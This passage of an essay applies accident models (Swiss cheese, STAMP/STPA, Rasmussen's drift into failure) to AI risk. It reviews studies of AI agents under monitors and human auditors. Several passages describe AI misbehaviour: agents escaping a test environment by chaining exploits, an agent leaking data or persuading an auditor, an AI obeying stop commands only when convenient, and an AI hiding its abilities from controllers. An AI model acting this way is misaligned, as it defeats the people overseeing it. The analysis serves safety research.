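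Independence is also harder to maintain against an opponent. In Reason's model, holes line up by chance, but a hacker or a capable AI can search for a way through and try again after each failure. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of getting past every layer, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 chained several exploits to get out, rather than relying on holes that happened to line up.

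### Is the model out of date?

CAIS's overview presents the Swiss cheese model as a good example of safe design. The CAIS textbook also recommends the model for AI, but a few pages later Hendrycks counts it among the component-failure models that safety engineers largely consider "overly simplistic and outdated", partly because such models neglect background conditions.

This criticism fits the textbook's version of the model better than Reason's. Reason's version includes latent conditions, which are background conditions he thought managers should look for before an accident. Hendrycks leaves these out and then criticizes the model for lacking something very similar.

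The claim about safety engineers also seems too strong. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2016 notes on system safety describe chain-of-failure thinking as the basis of most safety engineering, including the use of redundancy and barriers. The notes draw on the work of Nancy Leveson, a leading critic of that thinking, so there is no obvious reason to suspect that they exaggerate its popularity. Some influential researchers consider the approach outdated, but many engineers still use it.

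In *Safety III*, Leveson classes the Swiss cheese model as a linear model of accidents, along with H. W. Heinrich's domino model from the 1930s. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she calls it "simply another version" of Heinrich's model and criticizes it for assuming that barriers are independent. Her own model, STAMP, explains accidents as failures to control a system's behavior.

The comparison with dominoes is unconvincing. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, points out that each falling domino knocks over the next, whereas the failure of one barrier does not normally make the next one fail, and the next barrier usually stops the accident. Each failure is therefore necessary for the accident but not sufficient on its own. Hopkins also rejects Leveson's claim that the model ignores organizational causes. Reason's model allows for accidents like the losses of the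 space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, in which the crews did nothing unsafe and the holes came from decisions that managers had made before launch.

Leveson's objection about independence is more serious, at least for the textbook's arithmetic. Hopkins concedes that real barriers are often partly dependent and that the failure of one can sometimes cause the rest to fail, though he does not blame the model for this. He thinks major accidents happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, possibly for only a few organizational reasons, and seldom result from an extraordinary coincidence. If he is right, multiplying the failure rates of separate layers will make a badly run company look much safer than it is.

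Latent conditions are also the part of Reason's model that comes closest to explaining how an AI catastrophe could happen. One decision, such as setting a rushed release date, could weaken testing, monitoring and security at the same time, without any action by a terrorist or rogue AI. The CAIS version leaves out latent conditions and so loses most of this explanation.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker also criticizes the model in *Pure Reason*, his tribute to Reason, calling it static because it shows holes but not how they grow. Reason wrote that the holes move, and he once drew a mouse nibbling at a slice, but he said little about why defenses wear away. An AI company that inspected its safeguards once a year could miss this decline, since each safeguard might look acceptable while all of them were slowly getting worse.

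Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model mainly as a way to communicate. They argue that engineers, managers and regulators can all use the picture, and that it helped shift attention from individual mistakes to organizations. They also suggest that some of the criticism is commercial, because consultants have alternatives to sell. Reason admitted that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense.

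Evidence on how well people understand the picture is mixed. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a survey of health professionals who were comfortable with the model and were shown the picture without explanation. Only half understood that the arrow represented a path toward an accident, and only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Most thought that fixing a hole would improve safety, but few chose adding a barrier, although CAIS uses the picture largely to recommend more layers. Hendrycks and colleagues explain the picture in the overview, which should help, but readers who remember only the image may still forget the intended lesson.

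### When another layer makes things worse

When risk is calculated layer by layer, an extra safeguard can only reduce it. Perrow argued that a safeguard can also add risk, because it is a new part that can interact with the others in unexpected ways. Reason was more optimistic. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, he accepted that complex systems can contain more latent conditions but thought a simple system with poor defenses was more vulnerable than a complex one with good defenses.

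Hendrycks recommends redundancy in the textbook but also warns that operators with several monitoring systems may receive contradictory instructions and not know which to trust. One defense can also weaken another. People who avoid almost all social contact are less likely to catch a virus, but their immune systems may become weaker. Similarly, a careful operator may become less careful after handing part of the job to a machine.

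Dekker describes hospitals that tried to prevent drug errors by protecting nurses from interruptions. Some nurses wore bright vests marked "do not disturb", and others worked inside a structure like a phone booth. This made interruptions more likely, because colleagues could now find the nurses easily. He gives no figures, but the case shows how a sensible barrier can fail once people react to it.

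Complacency alone will not usually cancel the benefit of a new layer. Suppose a company has one safeguard that misses 10% of harmful events and adds an independent one that also misses 10%. The staff then relax so much that the original safeguard starts to miss 20%. Now 2% of harmful events get through both safeguards, which is twice as many as the company expected but only a fifth as many as before. The company would lose the whole benefit only if the original safeguard stopped working altogether.

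A safeguard is more dangerous when it creates a new route to disaster, as the sabotage alarm at Volk Field did. Hendrycks suggests, as one form of negative feedback, that developers could use AIs trained to disempower any AI that became too powerful. This carries a similar risk because such AIs would probably need to be very good at defeating other systems, so they could do great harm if they chose the wrong target or if someone stole them.

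A developer would therefore need to know, before adding a layer, both what it would stop and what it could do if it malfunctioned. Staff who review a log of an AI's actions the next morning may catch problems late, but the log cannot shut anything down by mistake. A watchdog that can cut off a hospital's AI system could stop an accident much sooner, but it would need its own safeguards.

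## Systems-theoretic safety and the Mars Polar Lander

Some accidents happen even though every part does its job. Nancy Leveson, the engineer who criticized the Swiss cheese model, has spent much of her career studying them. She started with no knowledge of software safety, when an engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned during her first week in a computer science department to ask for help with a torpedo project. By about 2000 she was discouraged, because engineers' diligent safety analyses did not seem to prevent many accidents. She decided that the analyses relied on assumptions made when machines were simpler. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) sets out her replacement, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

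### Safety as a control problem

Leveson treats safety as an emergent property, one that belongs to a whole system and not to any single part. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability by testing it on its own, but can't judge whether it is safe without knowing what flows through it and what the rest of the plant does when it closes.

In STAMP, safety depends on constraints, which are limits that a system must stay within. One constraint at the Bhopal pesticide plant, for example, was that water must never touch the toxic chemical that leaked in 1984. Constraints can conflict. An automated train's doors must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency.

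Several levels of control enforce these constraints. A regulator sets rules for a company, managers direct engineers, and software runs a machine. Each level limits what the level below can do and needs feedback on whether the limits are working. The textbook also describes a similar hierarchy by Jens Rasmussen, a pioneer of systems thinking about safety, with six levels from government down to the work being done.

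According to Leveson, a controller, whether it is a person, a committee or a program, needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. A household thermostat has a target temperature, a switch for the heating, and a thermometer. Its model is the built-in assumption that the thermometer shows the temperature of the room. If someone puts a hot lamp next to the thermometer, the thermostat will leave the heating off while the room gets colder, because its model no longer matches the room, even though no part has broken.

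### The loss of the Mars Polar Lander

In December 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, which was supposed to look for evidence of water. According to Leveson, the landing legs produced sensor noise when they unfolded during the descent. The noise was normal, and the legs were working properly. But the software engineers had been told to treat such signals as a sign of landing, so the software shut down the descent engines. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* reported that the engines shut down about 130 feet (40 meters) above the landing zone and that the spacecraft hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

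Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. The constraint was that the engines had to stay on until the spacecraft reached the surface. The software could control the engines and receive signals from the legs, but its model of the situation was wrong, like the thermostat's. More reliable legs or software would not have helped, since both met their specifications.

Nobody can confirm this account, though Leveson presents it as fact. According to SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, the lander was designed so that it could not communicate from shortly before it separated from the stage that had carried it to Mars until after it landed. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from JPL, the NASA laboratory responsible for the mission, was therefore written without data from the descent. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*,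 the investigators found "compelling evidence" of an early engine shutdown but considered six other causes plausible, such as the parachute hitting the lander or a tiny meteoroid damaging its heat shield.

The missing data is itself a control problem, because NASA could not observe the most dangerous minutes of the mission and so could not be sure what to fix before the next one. An AI company that kept no records of what its agents did would have the same difficulty after an accident.

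Whether every part worked as designed is also debatable. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that engineers missed the false signals in testing because the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly, and that nobody repeated the tests with the correct wiring. The official explanation was "inadequate software design and test". Someone could reasonably call software that cannot ignore expected noise a faulty component. Leveson would reply that a part fails only if it does not meet its requirements, and that here the requirements were wrong. That defends her description of the spacecraft, but not of the testing, which clearly went wrong.

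A component-failure model could describe the crash as a chain of events in which noise caused a false signal, which caused an early shutdown. The remedy would be correcting the software, which engineers did for a later lander. With STAMP, investigators also examine the levels above the software, such as whoever decided not to repeat the test. Outside reviewers estimated that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30%, which may help explain such decisions. A good investigator might ask about those decisions anyway, but would find no reason in the chain of events to look beyond the software.

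### The four steps of STPA

STAMP explains accidents. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same ideas to look for possible accidents before they happen. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
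3. Go through each control action and ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain why someone would take the unsafe action, or why a correct action would not work.

STPA defines a hazard more narrowly than the CAIS texts do, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The textbook's shark is a hazard in the CAIS sense, but a lifeguard using STPA would call the hazard "swimmers are in the water when sharks may be near". The lifeguard cannot control the shark but can close the beach. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that swimmers must not be in the water when sharks may be near.

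A control action can be unsafe in four ways. A controller may fail to take it when it is needed, take it when it causes a hazard, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late.

### A worked example: releasing a model

For example, an AI company deciding whether to release a new model might want to avoid two losses. People could die in an attack the model made easier, or the company could permanently lose the ability to correct or withdraw the model. One hazard is that the public can use a model whose dangerous abilities exceed its safeguards, which could lead to the first loss. Another is that outsiders can copy the model, which could lead to both. The rest of this example follows the first hazard.

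A simple control structure might look like this:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The company | Sets rules for testing and reporting | Incident reports |
| Board | Chief executive | Sets the release policy | Regular risk reports |
| Chief executive | Release team | Approves or refuses a release | Safety test results |
| Release team | The model in public use | Opens, limits or cuts off access | Usage logs and complaints |

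The chief executive's approval could be unsafe in each of the four ways:

| Kind of unsafe action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The chief executive does not approve an update that fixes a known weakness, so the public keeps using the weaker version |
| Taken when it causes a hazard | The chief executive approves a model whose safeguards no longer work |
| Wrong time or order | The chief executive approves the release before the team has set up monitoring |
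| Wrong duration | The approval stays in force after the company gives the model powerful new tools |

Whether refusing a release is safe depends on what people will use in the meantime. The first example is easy to overlook because refusing sounds like the safe choice.

For the second example, suppose the company requires a passing safety test before any release. On Monday, the testers correctly report that the model refuses to help with attacks. On Wednesday, engineers train the model a little more because trial customers complained that it refuses harmless requests. This solves that problem but also makes the model more willing to help attackers. On Friday, the chief executive reads Monday's report and approves the release.

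The testers were accurate, the engineers did what customers wanted, and the chief executive followed the policy. As with the lander, the controller acted on a real signal but misunderstood what it meant. A second team of testers would not have helped if it had also examined Monday's version. The company could instead make every approval expire when the model changes, and require testers to identify the exact version in their reports.

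This example shows how STAMP can trace danger to ordinary decisions, as a distinct theory of catastrophe must. The harm still requires an attacker, but the company exposed the public without malice, a rogue AI or pressure from a rival. Even so, STAMP is as hard to test as Perrow's theory, because an investigator can find an unenforced constraint after almost any accident. STPA is easier to judge because engineers can check whether it finds real problems that other methods miss.

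### What CAIS took from Leveson

Hendrycks and Mazeika, who adapted Leveson's control diagram in 2022, also used her ideas to argue against looking for a single root cause. They preferred to ask how a failure arose from various factors, such as the cost of safety features, safety teams' resources, leaders' judgment, and whether researchers are rewarded for safety work that does not make AI more capable. They therefore accepted research that reduces risk only indirectly, as the Pragmatic AI Safety posts had.

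This conclusion is fair, since a tool that makes monitoring cheaper could help prevent accidents that nobody can describe yet. But analysts using STPA still have to explain how a measure would help. They trace each unsafe action to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so that others can check the reasoning. Without that step, almost any research could count as an indirect contribution to safety.

In the textbook, Hendrycks describes STAMP accurately, including the need for controllers to have correct models and good feedback. He also reproduces much of Leveson's table of old and new assumptions about accidents. For example, the table replaces the assumption that operators cause most accidents with the idea that their errors are products of their environment, and blaming someone with understanding how the whole system behaved.

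Hendrycks's version of the table leaves out the row in which Leveson denies that highly reliable software is necessarily safe, although it is the row closest to AI. He also omits her doubts about probabilistic risk analysis, which would be hard to square with the textbook's risk equation. Leveson writes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, but Hendrycks keeps only "not sufficient". The omission of "not necessary" matters for AI because it implies that people might use an unreliable model safely if the system around it catches the errors. Both tables include the tendency of systems to migrate toward higher risk, but Hendrycks drops Leveson's point that this is predictable and preventable.

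The main CAIS texts describe Leveson's approach and adopt her general view of accidents, but they do not appear to carry out an STPA. The textbook mentions STPA in two sentences and omits the four kinds of unsafe action. The worked example in the 2022 paper is about anomaly detection, and the paper's analysis tool, the X-Risk Sheet, helps researchers assess their own papers.

### STPA studies of frontier AI

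Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and has access to confidential code. The company does not know whether it can trust the agent, so it uses automated monitors and human auditors. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) for this setup. Mylius listed 18 hazards but concentrated on one, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company.

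He then examined four unsafe control actions in detail. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because managers want to finish an important project and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. In another, the system sends a command to reset the agent's memory, but the reset fails because of a bug and nothing checks the result. In a third, the agent has persuaded an auditor to approve suspicious work.

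Mylius argues that an unstructured analysis may miss such causes. AI companies' safety policies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but he found no systematic method in them for identifying hazards. His comparison provides some evidence for his argument, but it is not a strong test, because the earlier safety case was only a sketch and a longer analysis will usually find things a shorter one leaves out. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

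Some evidence from outside AI safety suggests that STPA is worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers used it part-time for five months to study the reliability of a service. They found defects, and fixing these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius doesn't report any AI company running a similar trial on a frontier model.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) tried to make the last step of STPA easier for people who run systems containing AI. For each part of a simple control loop, in which people control a process that includes an AI model, they listed ways AI could cause a loss of control. For instance, the human controller might be too slow to keep up, or the AI might obey a command to stop only when stopping suited its own goals. They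 demonstrated the list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

Barrett and colleagues list an AI with the wrong goals as one cause among many. STPA can therefore include rogue AI, but it does not explain why an AI would acquire such goals. That requires alignment research, which they leave outside their framework. They also exclude systems with several AI agents, AIs that modify their own training, and the regulators and managers above the human controller. These omissions are large because the excluded cases include many of the catastrophes that CAIS worries about.

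The most detailed of these studies, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), looks at AI agents that write code inside the companies that develop them. The study reconstructs a typical developer from public documents and analyzes it with STPA and two related methods. It assumes that the company already has substantial safeguards, including monitoring, human code review, and restrictions on what agents can do.

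The STPA by Carlucci and colleagues covers eight hazards and focuses on safeguards that do not match the model's actual abilities. One unsafe action is a stop command that reaches an agent after it has done harm. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, for example when staff recognize the danger but need time to get approval, or when a warning sits in a queue. They also question whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay can keep up with a fast agent.

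One of the related methods was used to check whether the companies' published safety policies describe a complete control structure. The policies name someone who can expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. They also leave unclear who can pause a model and who must report incidents. Companies may have assigned these jobs privately, so the finding concerns what outsiders can verify and may not reflect how the companies work. A regulator could still use it to ask for the missing names.

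The other related method is to look for problems that arise in normal work. For example, an agent usually submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. A problem can also appear suddenly if a company upgrades the agent but keeps monitors tuned for the previous model.

Carlucci and colleagues write that tests of a model alone would not reveal these problems. That seems right, since the problems lie in how people use and supervise the model. But they had no data from inside a company, so they could not show that the problems occur, or how often. They also note that other analysts might draw the control structure differently and get other results. A language model suggested many of their scenarios, which reduces the work but could give the analysis the same gaps as any safeguards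 built on that model.

### Institutions and the people affected

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, thinks AI safety researchers have paid too little attention to Leveson's lessons. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he criticizes research in the tradition of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for concentrating on the internals of AI systems, such as their objectives and training data. He argues that designers also need to consider the institutions that use a system and the people it affects.

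He gives the example of a Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt and lost their homes. The authorities had used a system that classified people by risk, with algorithms that discriminated by ethnicity and income. In Leveson's terms, the controllers had a poor model of the process because it did not include what a false accusation would do to a family. A more accurate algorithm would have made fewer false accusations, but the families still wrongly accused would have needed a way to challenge them.

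Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, extends this criticism to the first full International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts helped write. He argues that the report wrongly equates the reliability of models with safety. He also calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron, reasoning that people can judge safety only in a particular setting, but developers build general-purpose models for settings they cannot foresee. For many critical uses, he would prefer simpler systems that engineers can understand.

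One reply is that some properties of a model matter in almost every setting. If a model readily explains how to make a dangerous pathogen, a hospital and a school both have reason to worry. Technical work on the model also becomes more important if someone steals it, because the thief can use it outside the company's institutions. If safety belongs only to whole systems, a general-purpose model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, so "oxymoron" seems too strong. Dobbe acknowledges that the international report recognizes the need for system safety, although its summary does not mention it.

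His point about affected people is harder to answer. CAIS considers institutions at length, but mostly as bodies that control AI from above. STPA does not automatically correct this, since the analyst chooses which losses count. All six losses in Mylius's analysis are the AI company's, including lost productivity and damage to its reputation, though Mylius notes that a full analysis could include other people's losses. Carlucci and colleagues also define losses from the developer's point of view and treat harm to society as a matter for a higher level.

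Dobbe wants vulnerable people to take part when designers make these choices. In the imaginary release decision, this could mean asking hospitals and local officials what they would need to know about a new model, and giving them a direct way to report problems. This would not settle every dispute, because some people might want a model released quickly to help them, while others would bear more of the risk. But the company would have to hear from both groups before deciding which losses to prevent.

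### Could constraints bind a far more capable AI?

The opposite objection is that system safety places too few requirements on the AI itself. Unlike a valve, a superintelligent AI might study its controller and look for a way around the rules. Controllers could meet one of Leveson's four conditions by having a sensible goal, but fail to meet another because the AI hid its behavior from them, blocked their commands, or acted in ways that nobody could model. Another layer of managers would not restore control if they relied on the same false information.

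Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether STPA can be applied to such systems, and that no current evidence supports doing so. But they suggest that an analysis could still be useful if it showed designers that they could not control a proposed system and therefore should not build it. Leveson similarly argues that the surest way to prevent a nuclear bomb from going off by accident is not to build one.

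Their other reply is that the weaker party sometimes controls the stronger. A chief executive can direct an organization of thousands of people who together know far more than any one person. The comparison is imperfect, as Barrett and colleagues admit, because an AI could be much faster and could deceive people on a larger scale. Employees also check one another and usually have some reason to want the company to survive, which might not be true of copies of one AI.

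Leveson's constraints also include limits that designers build into a system, not only those a supervisor imposes. Successful alignment would be a built-in limit, since the AI would not want to do what the constraint forbids. STAMP does not explain how to achieve alignment, but it shows why a controller who cannot observe or stop an AI has to rely almost entirely on its goals.

The reply about not building the system works only if people recognize the danger in time. An AI that concealed its abilities during testing could lead them to draw a control structure that only looked adequate. STPA is therefore most useful before a company has such a system, when the main controllers are still the people who decide what to train and release. An analyst can then ask what evidence would show that the controllers could still observe and stop the AI, and who has the authority to halt the project if that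 evidence is missing.

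## Gradual drift into failure as a route to existential risk

A control structure that works when a company sets it up may not work a year later. For example, a reviewer might skip an agent's logs during a busy week, find that nothing goes wrong, and keep skipping them. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained why such changes tend to increase danger.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

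Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization fails financially. Beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept. The third is the limit of safe performance, and crossing it can cause an accident if the crossing can't be reversed.

Inside this space, people keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, which moves work away from economic failure and overwork and toward the limit of safety.

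Layers of defense can hide how close that limit is. If one of several safeguards lapses, the others still hold and nothing visible happens, so nobody has a pressing reason to restore it. Rasmussen concluded that layered defenses tend to wear away over time where pressure to save money dominates. This helps explain how the holes in the layers of the Swiss cheese model grow.

One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable, while time pressure and the design of the berth had changed how the crew docked. Different departments and firms made the decisions behind these changes, and none could see the whole situation. Rasmussen thought that removing the final trigger of such an accident would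 achieve little, because something else would probably trigger it later.

Rasmussen traced the pressures through six levels: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its managers, its staff, and the work itself. His chart of a truck accident that spilled oil into a water supply runs from snow and a speeding driver up to road budgets and national transport policy. The levels also change at different speeds, with technology moving faster than management and management faster than the law. He noted that American regulators typically took six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules.

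Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would last, because people adapt to them, as drivers may with better brakes. Safety campaigns counteract cost-cutting only while they are running. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near it.

In the textbook, Hendrycks warns that conditions can migrate toward danger under "environmental pressures". He leaves out the boundaries of cost and workload, which explain why conditions move in that direction. He also tells readers to enforce safety boundaries without mentioning Rasmussen's advice to make them visible. Making them visible may be harder for an AI company than enforcing them, since nobody knows exactly where they are.

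### Drift at Alaska Airlines

Dekker developed this idea under the name drift into failure. His main example, described by Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, is an Alaska Airlines jet that crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A large screw turned inside a nut to move part of the tail up and down. Without enough grease, the nut's thread wore away until it failed. Over the years, the airline industry had let mechanics grease the screw less and less often:

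| When | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s (manufacturer's advice) | 300–350 |
| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 |

The final interval was roughly eight times the original, although no single change after 1985 lengthened it by more than about 60%. The time between checks for wear also grew, with the regulator's agreement, from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Nobody had to record the measurements, so nobody could track the wear as it increased. In 1997 a check found the looseness between screw and nut exactly at the allowed limit. A second check gave a better result, and the aircraft went back into service with the same parts.

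Drift may not explain the whole accident. The recovered screw showed no sign of adequate grease from the last scheduled lubrication, so a mechanic may have failed to do the job properly. But the longer schedule made such a lapse much more serious. Under the original advice, one missed lubrication would have left the screw without fresh grease for about 600 hours, but by 1996 it could leave the screw without fresh grease for more than 5,000 hours.

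In *Drifting into failure*, Dekker (2013) lists five features of drift. Organizations face scarcity and competition, and they adapt in small steps. Minor early choices can have large effects later, as when NASA reclassified foam striking the space shuttle Columbia as a maintenance issue. The technology is unruly, because it behaves differently in use than its designers expected. Finally, the committees and regulators meant to protect an organization can help make each step look acceptable.

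This drift depends on a lack of feedback. Managers quickly learn how much a shortcut saves but may never learn how much it reduced safety. They then treat each success as proof that the last step was safe, which is part of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Dekker adds that even a monopoly often has scarce resources. An AI company with no rivals could therefore also drift, though probably more slowly.

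### From accidents to existential risk

Hendrycks extends the idea of drift into failure from single organizations to humanity in a short section of the textbook. He warns that the scenarios people use to illustrate AI risk are simpler than real events, and that many minor events could accumulate until society drifts toward an existential risk.

The argument is that moderate harms can escalate and separate risks can combine. Power inequality, disinformation and automation already cause harm that few people consider existential, but AI could push them to extremes. The result might be totalitarian government, or enfeeblement, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer manage without it. A problem that would be tolerable alone can also make another one catastrophic.

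Third, social turbulence makes such drift more likely. During a war, people might neglect AI safety to deal with more urgent threats, or hurry to give AI systems more power because the systems could help. The systems might also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar, chaotic conditions.

To illustrate the second step, Hendrycks imagines a race between AI developers that leads one company to spend less on information security. A powerful model leaks as a result, making it more likely that someone malicious will use it to release a deadly pathogen. The race increases the danger from misuse rather than causing the catastrophe by putting an unsafe product on the market.

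An indirect cause could account for most of a risk. As an invented example, suppose a company with strong security has a 1% chance of a leak each year, one with weak security has a 5% chance, and 2% of leaks lead to a deadly release. The annual risk of a deadly release is then 0.02% with strong security and 0.1% with weak security. If the race caused the weak security, it accounts for four-fifths of the 0.1% risk, even though an investigator would probably blame the attacker.

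The example contains little drift, however. One major decision, the cut in security spending, leads to a linear chain of events that a component-failure model could also describe. The example also depends on both a race and a terrorist, so it does not show how accidents alone could lead to catastrophe. A better example of drift would be a company that gives a few more contractors access each month, postpones an audit twice and leaves a faulty alarm unrepaired, while every quarter passes without a theft.

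### Broad and narrow interventions

Hendrycks concludes that broad interventions may be more effective than targeting existential risks precisely. He criticizes earlier efforts for focusing narrowly on risks directly from AI systems and for relying mainly on technical research. Because nobody can predict every combination of risks, he also wants social and organizational measures, including some against threats that do not yet look catastrophic.

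The criticism applies to the 2016 list of technical problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but it is less fair to the field as a whole, since Maas was already writing about regulating AI accidents in 2018.

The leak example only partly supports the preference for broad measures. Two fairly narrow measures, stronger security at the company and screening orders for dangerous DNA, could each break the chain of events. Slowing the race would reduce many other risks too, but nobody has a reliable way to do it, whereas a company can improve its security next month. Unpredictability is a good reason to value measures that help in many scenarios, but it doesn't show that any particular broad measure works. Hendrycks doesn't compare the measures' costs or results.

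### What would make the loss permanent?

Drift can explain why a plant explodes or an aircraft crashes. But people recover from such accidents, whereas an existential catastrophe would be permanent.

The 2008 financial crisis is a closer parallel to the textbook's claim, because much of the world economy drifted together. In Dekker's account, investors, banks and ratings agencies all came to rely on a formula from 2000 that expressed the chance of loans failing together as a single number. Each firm had a reason to use it because its competitors did. When house prices stopped rising, lending almost stopped worldwide, and the number of homeless families in the United States rose by 30% within two years. Lending eventually resumed, which shows that even a very large failure is not necessarily permanent.

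Whether a catastrophe is permanent depends on what happens after a system crosses the boundary, which Rasmussen's model does not specify. In the leak example, the pathogen would have to kill everyone or leave too few survivors to rebuild. A totalitarian government would have to be much harder to overthrow than past ones, perhaps because AI systems had replaced its soldiers and police. The reasons for permanence come from biology, politics and theories of rogue AI, not from the study of accidents.

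Drift could help make a failure permanent by eroding the ability to recover. Suppose a hospital uses AI to schedule treatment. It stops training staff to do this by hand, then stops keeping paper records, and finally loses the last manager who remembers the old system. None of this causes trouble while the AI works. If power companies, banks and governments did the same, people might be unable to take back control after a failure, which is related to what some writers call gradual disempowerment. But people can relearn lost skills, so the argument is incomplete without an explanation of why they would run out of time or be prevented from doing so.

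### A rising hazard

If safety drifts, the arithmetic of nines is misleading because it assumes that the chance of catastrophe is the same every year. The table below uses invented hazard rates for illustration and is not a forecast. The median failure is the year in which the cumulative chance of catastrophe passes 50%.

| Hazard in the first year | How it changes | Median failure |
|---|---|---|
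| 0.1% | Stays the same | Year 693 |
| 0.01% | Stays the same | Year 6,932 |
| 0.1% | Doubles every year | Year 10 |
| 0.01% | Doubles every year | Year 13 |
| 0.1% | Doubles every two years | Year 17 |
| 0.1% | Doubles every year, but returns to 0.1% after every fifth year | Year 114 |

One more nine of reliability cuts the hazard tenfold. This delays the median failure by more than 6,000 years if the hazard is steady, but by only three years if it doubles every year, because 3.3 doublings cancel the improvement. When the hazard is doubling, halving the speed of the drift helps more than the extra nine, and undoing the drift every five years, as a thorough inspection might, helps most.

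A safety target needs to cover the trend in risk as well as its current level. Over ten years, a hazard that starts at 0.01% a year and doubles annually gives about a 10% chance of catastrophe. A steady hazard of 0.1% a year gives about 1%, even though it starts ten times higher. Real hazards would not double so regularly, and nobody has measured how quickly the risk from AI is changing.

### Can people recognize drift before an accident?

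Dekker is pessimistic about insiders' ability to notice drift. Mechanics at Alaska Airlines often greased the screw at night, standing in the basket of a lift truck and reaching through panels barely big enough for one hand. They had no reason to report this as an incident, because they always did the job that way. Dekker concludes that accidents in very safe industries are preceded by normal work rather than by incidents that anyone would report. If he is right, even an excellent system for reporting near misses could fail to reveal drift. *Drifting into failure* (2014), an article with the same title as Dekker's chapter, similarly describes the growing risk before an accident as "essentially unrecognised".

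The lubrication intervals were recorded, though, and plotting them would have shown a steep rise. It was harder to know how long an interval was too long. The original advice might have been overcautious, and airlines have presumably extended many other intervals without harm. Nobody writes case studies about those extensions, so drift may look like a better predictor of accidents than it is. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the movement toward the boundary in a computer simulation, but this shows only that Rasmussen's reasoning is coherent, not how often real organizations drift this way.

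Noticing that a system is becoming fragile may be enough, even if nobody can predict the accident. Melbourne Business School's *Why industrial disasters occur and how they can be avoided* makes this case about Lac-Mégantic, the Canadian town where a runaway oil train killed 47 people in 2013. It argues that nobody could have predicted the disaster, but someone might have noticed that railways were running long, heavy trains without adapting the tracks, routes or parking rules.

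Dekker does not think failure is inevitable. Small steps give people frequent chances to reconsider, and reversing a small step is usually easy. He recommends bringing in outsiders, who may be surprised by things that insiders no longer notice, although regulators can gradually adopt a company's view of what is risky. An AI company could help outsiders by keeping a dated record of every change to its safeguards. The outsiders should compare current practice with the original rules, because comparing it with last year's rules would show only the latest small step.

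### Changing commitments at AI companies

AI companies' published safety policies allow this kind of comparison, at least for their promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The exceptions to Anthropic's promise to pause grew broader. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the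 promise and turned some future safeguards, including protection against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, and more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory study ended. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and Anthropic thought a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition".

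These reasons closely match the pressures Rasmussen described, including the delay between new technology and the rules for it. But Anthropic announced the change openly, kept its existing safeguards, and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. The widening of the exception looks more like drift, because it appeared in a footnote and many people apparently continued to believe the promise was binding.

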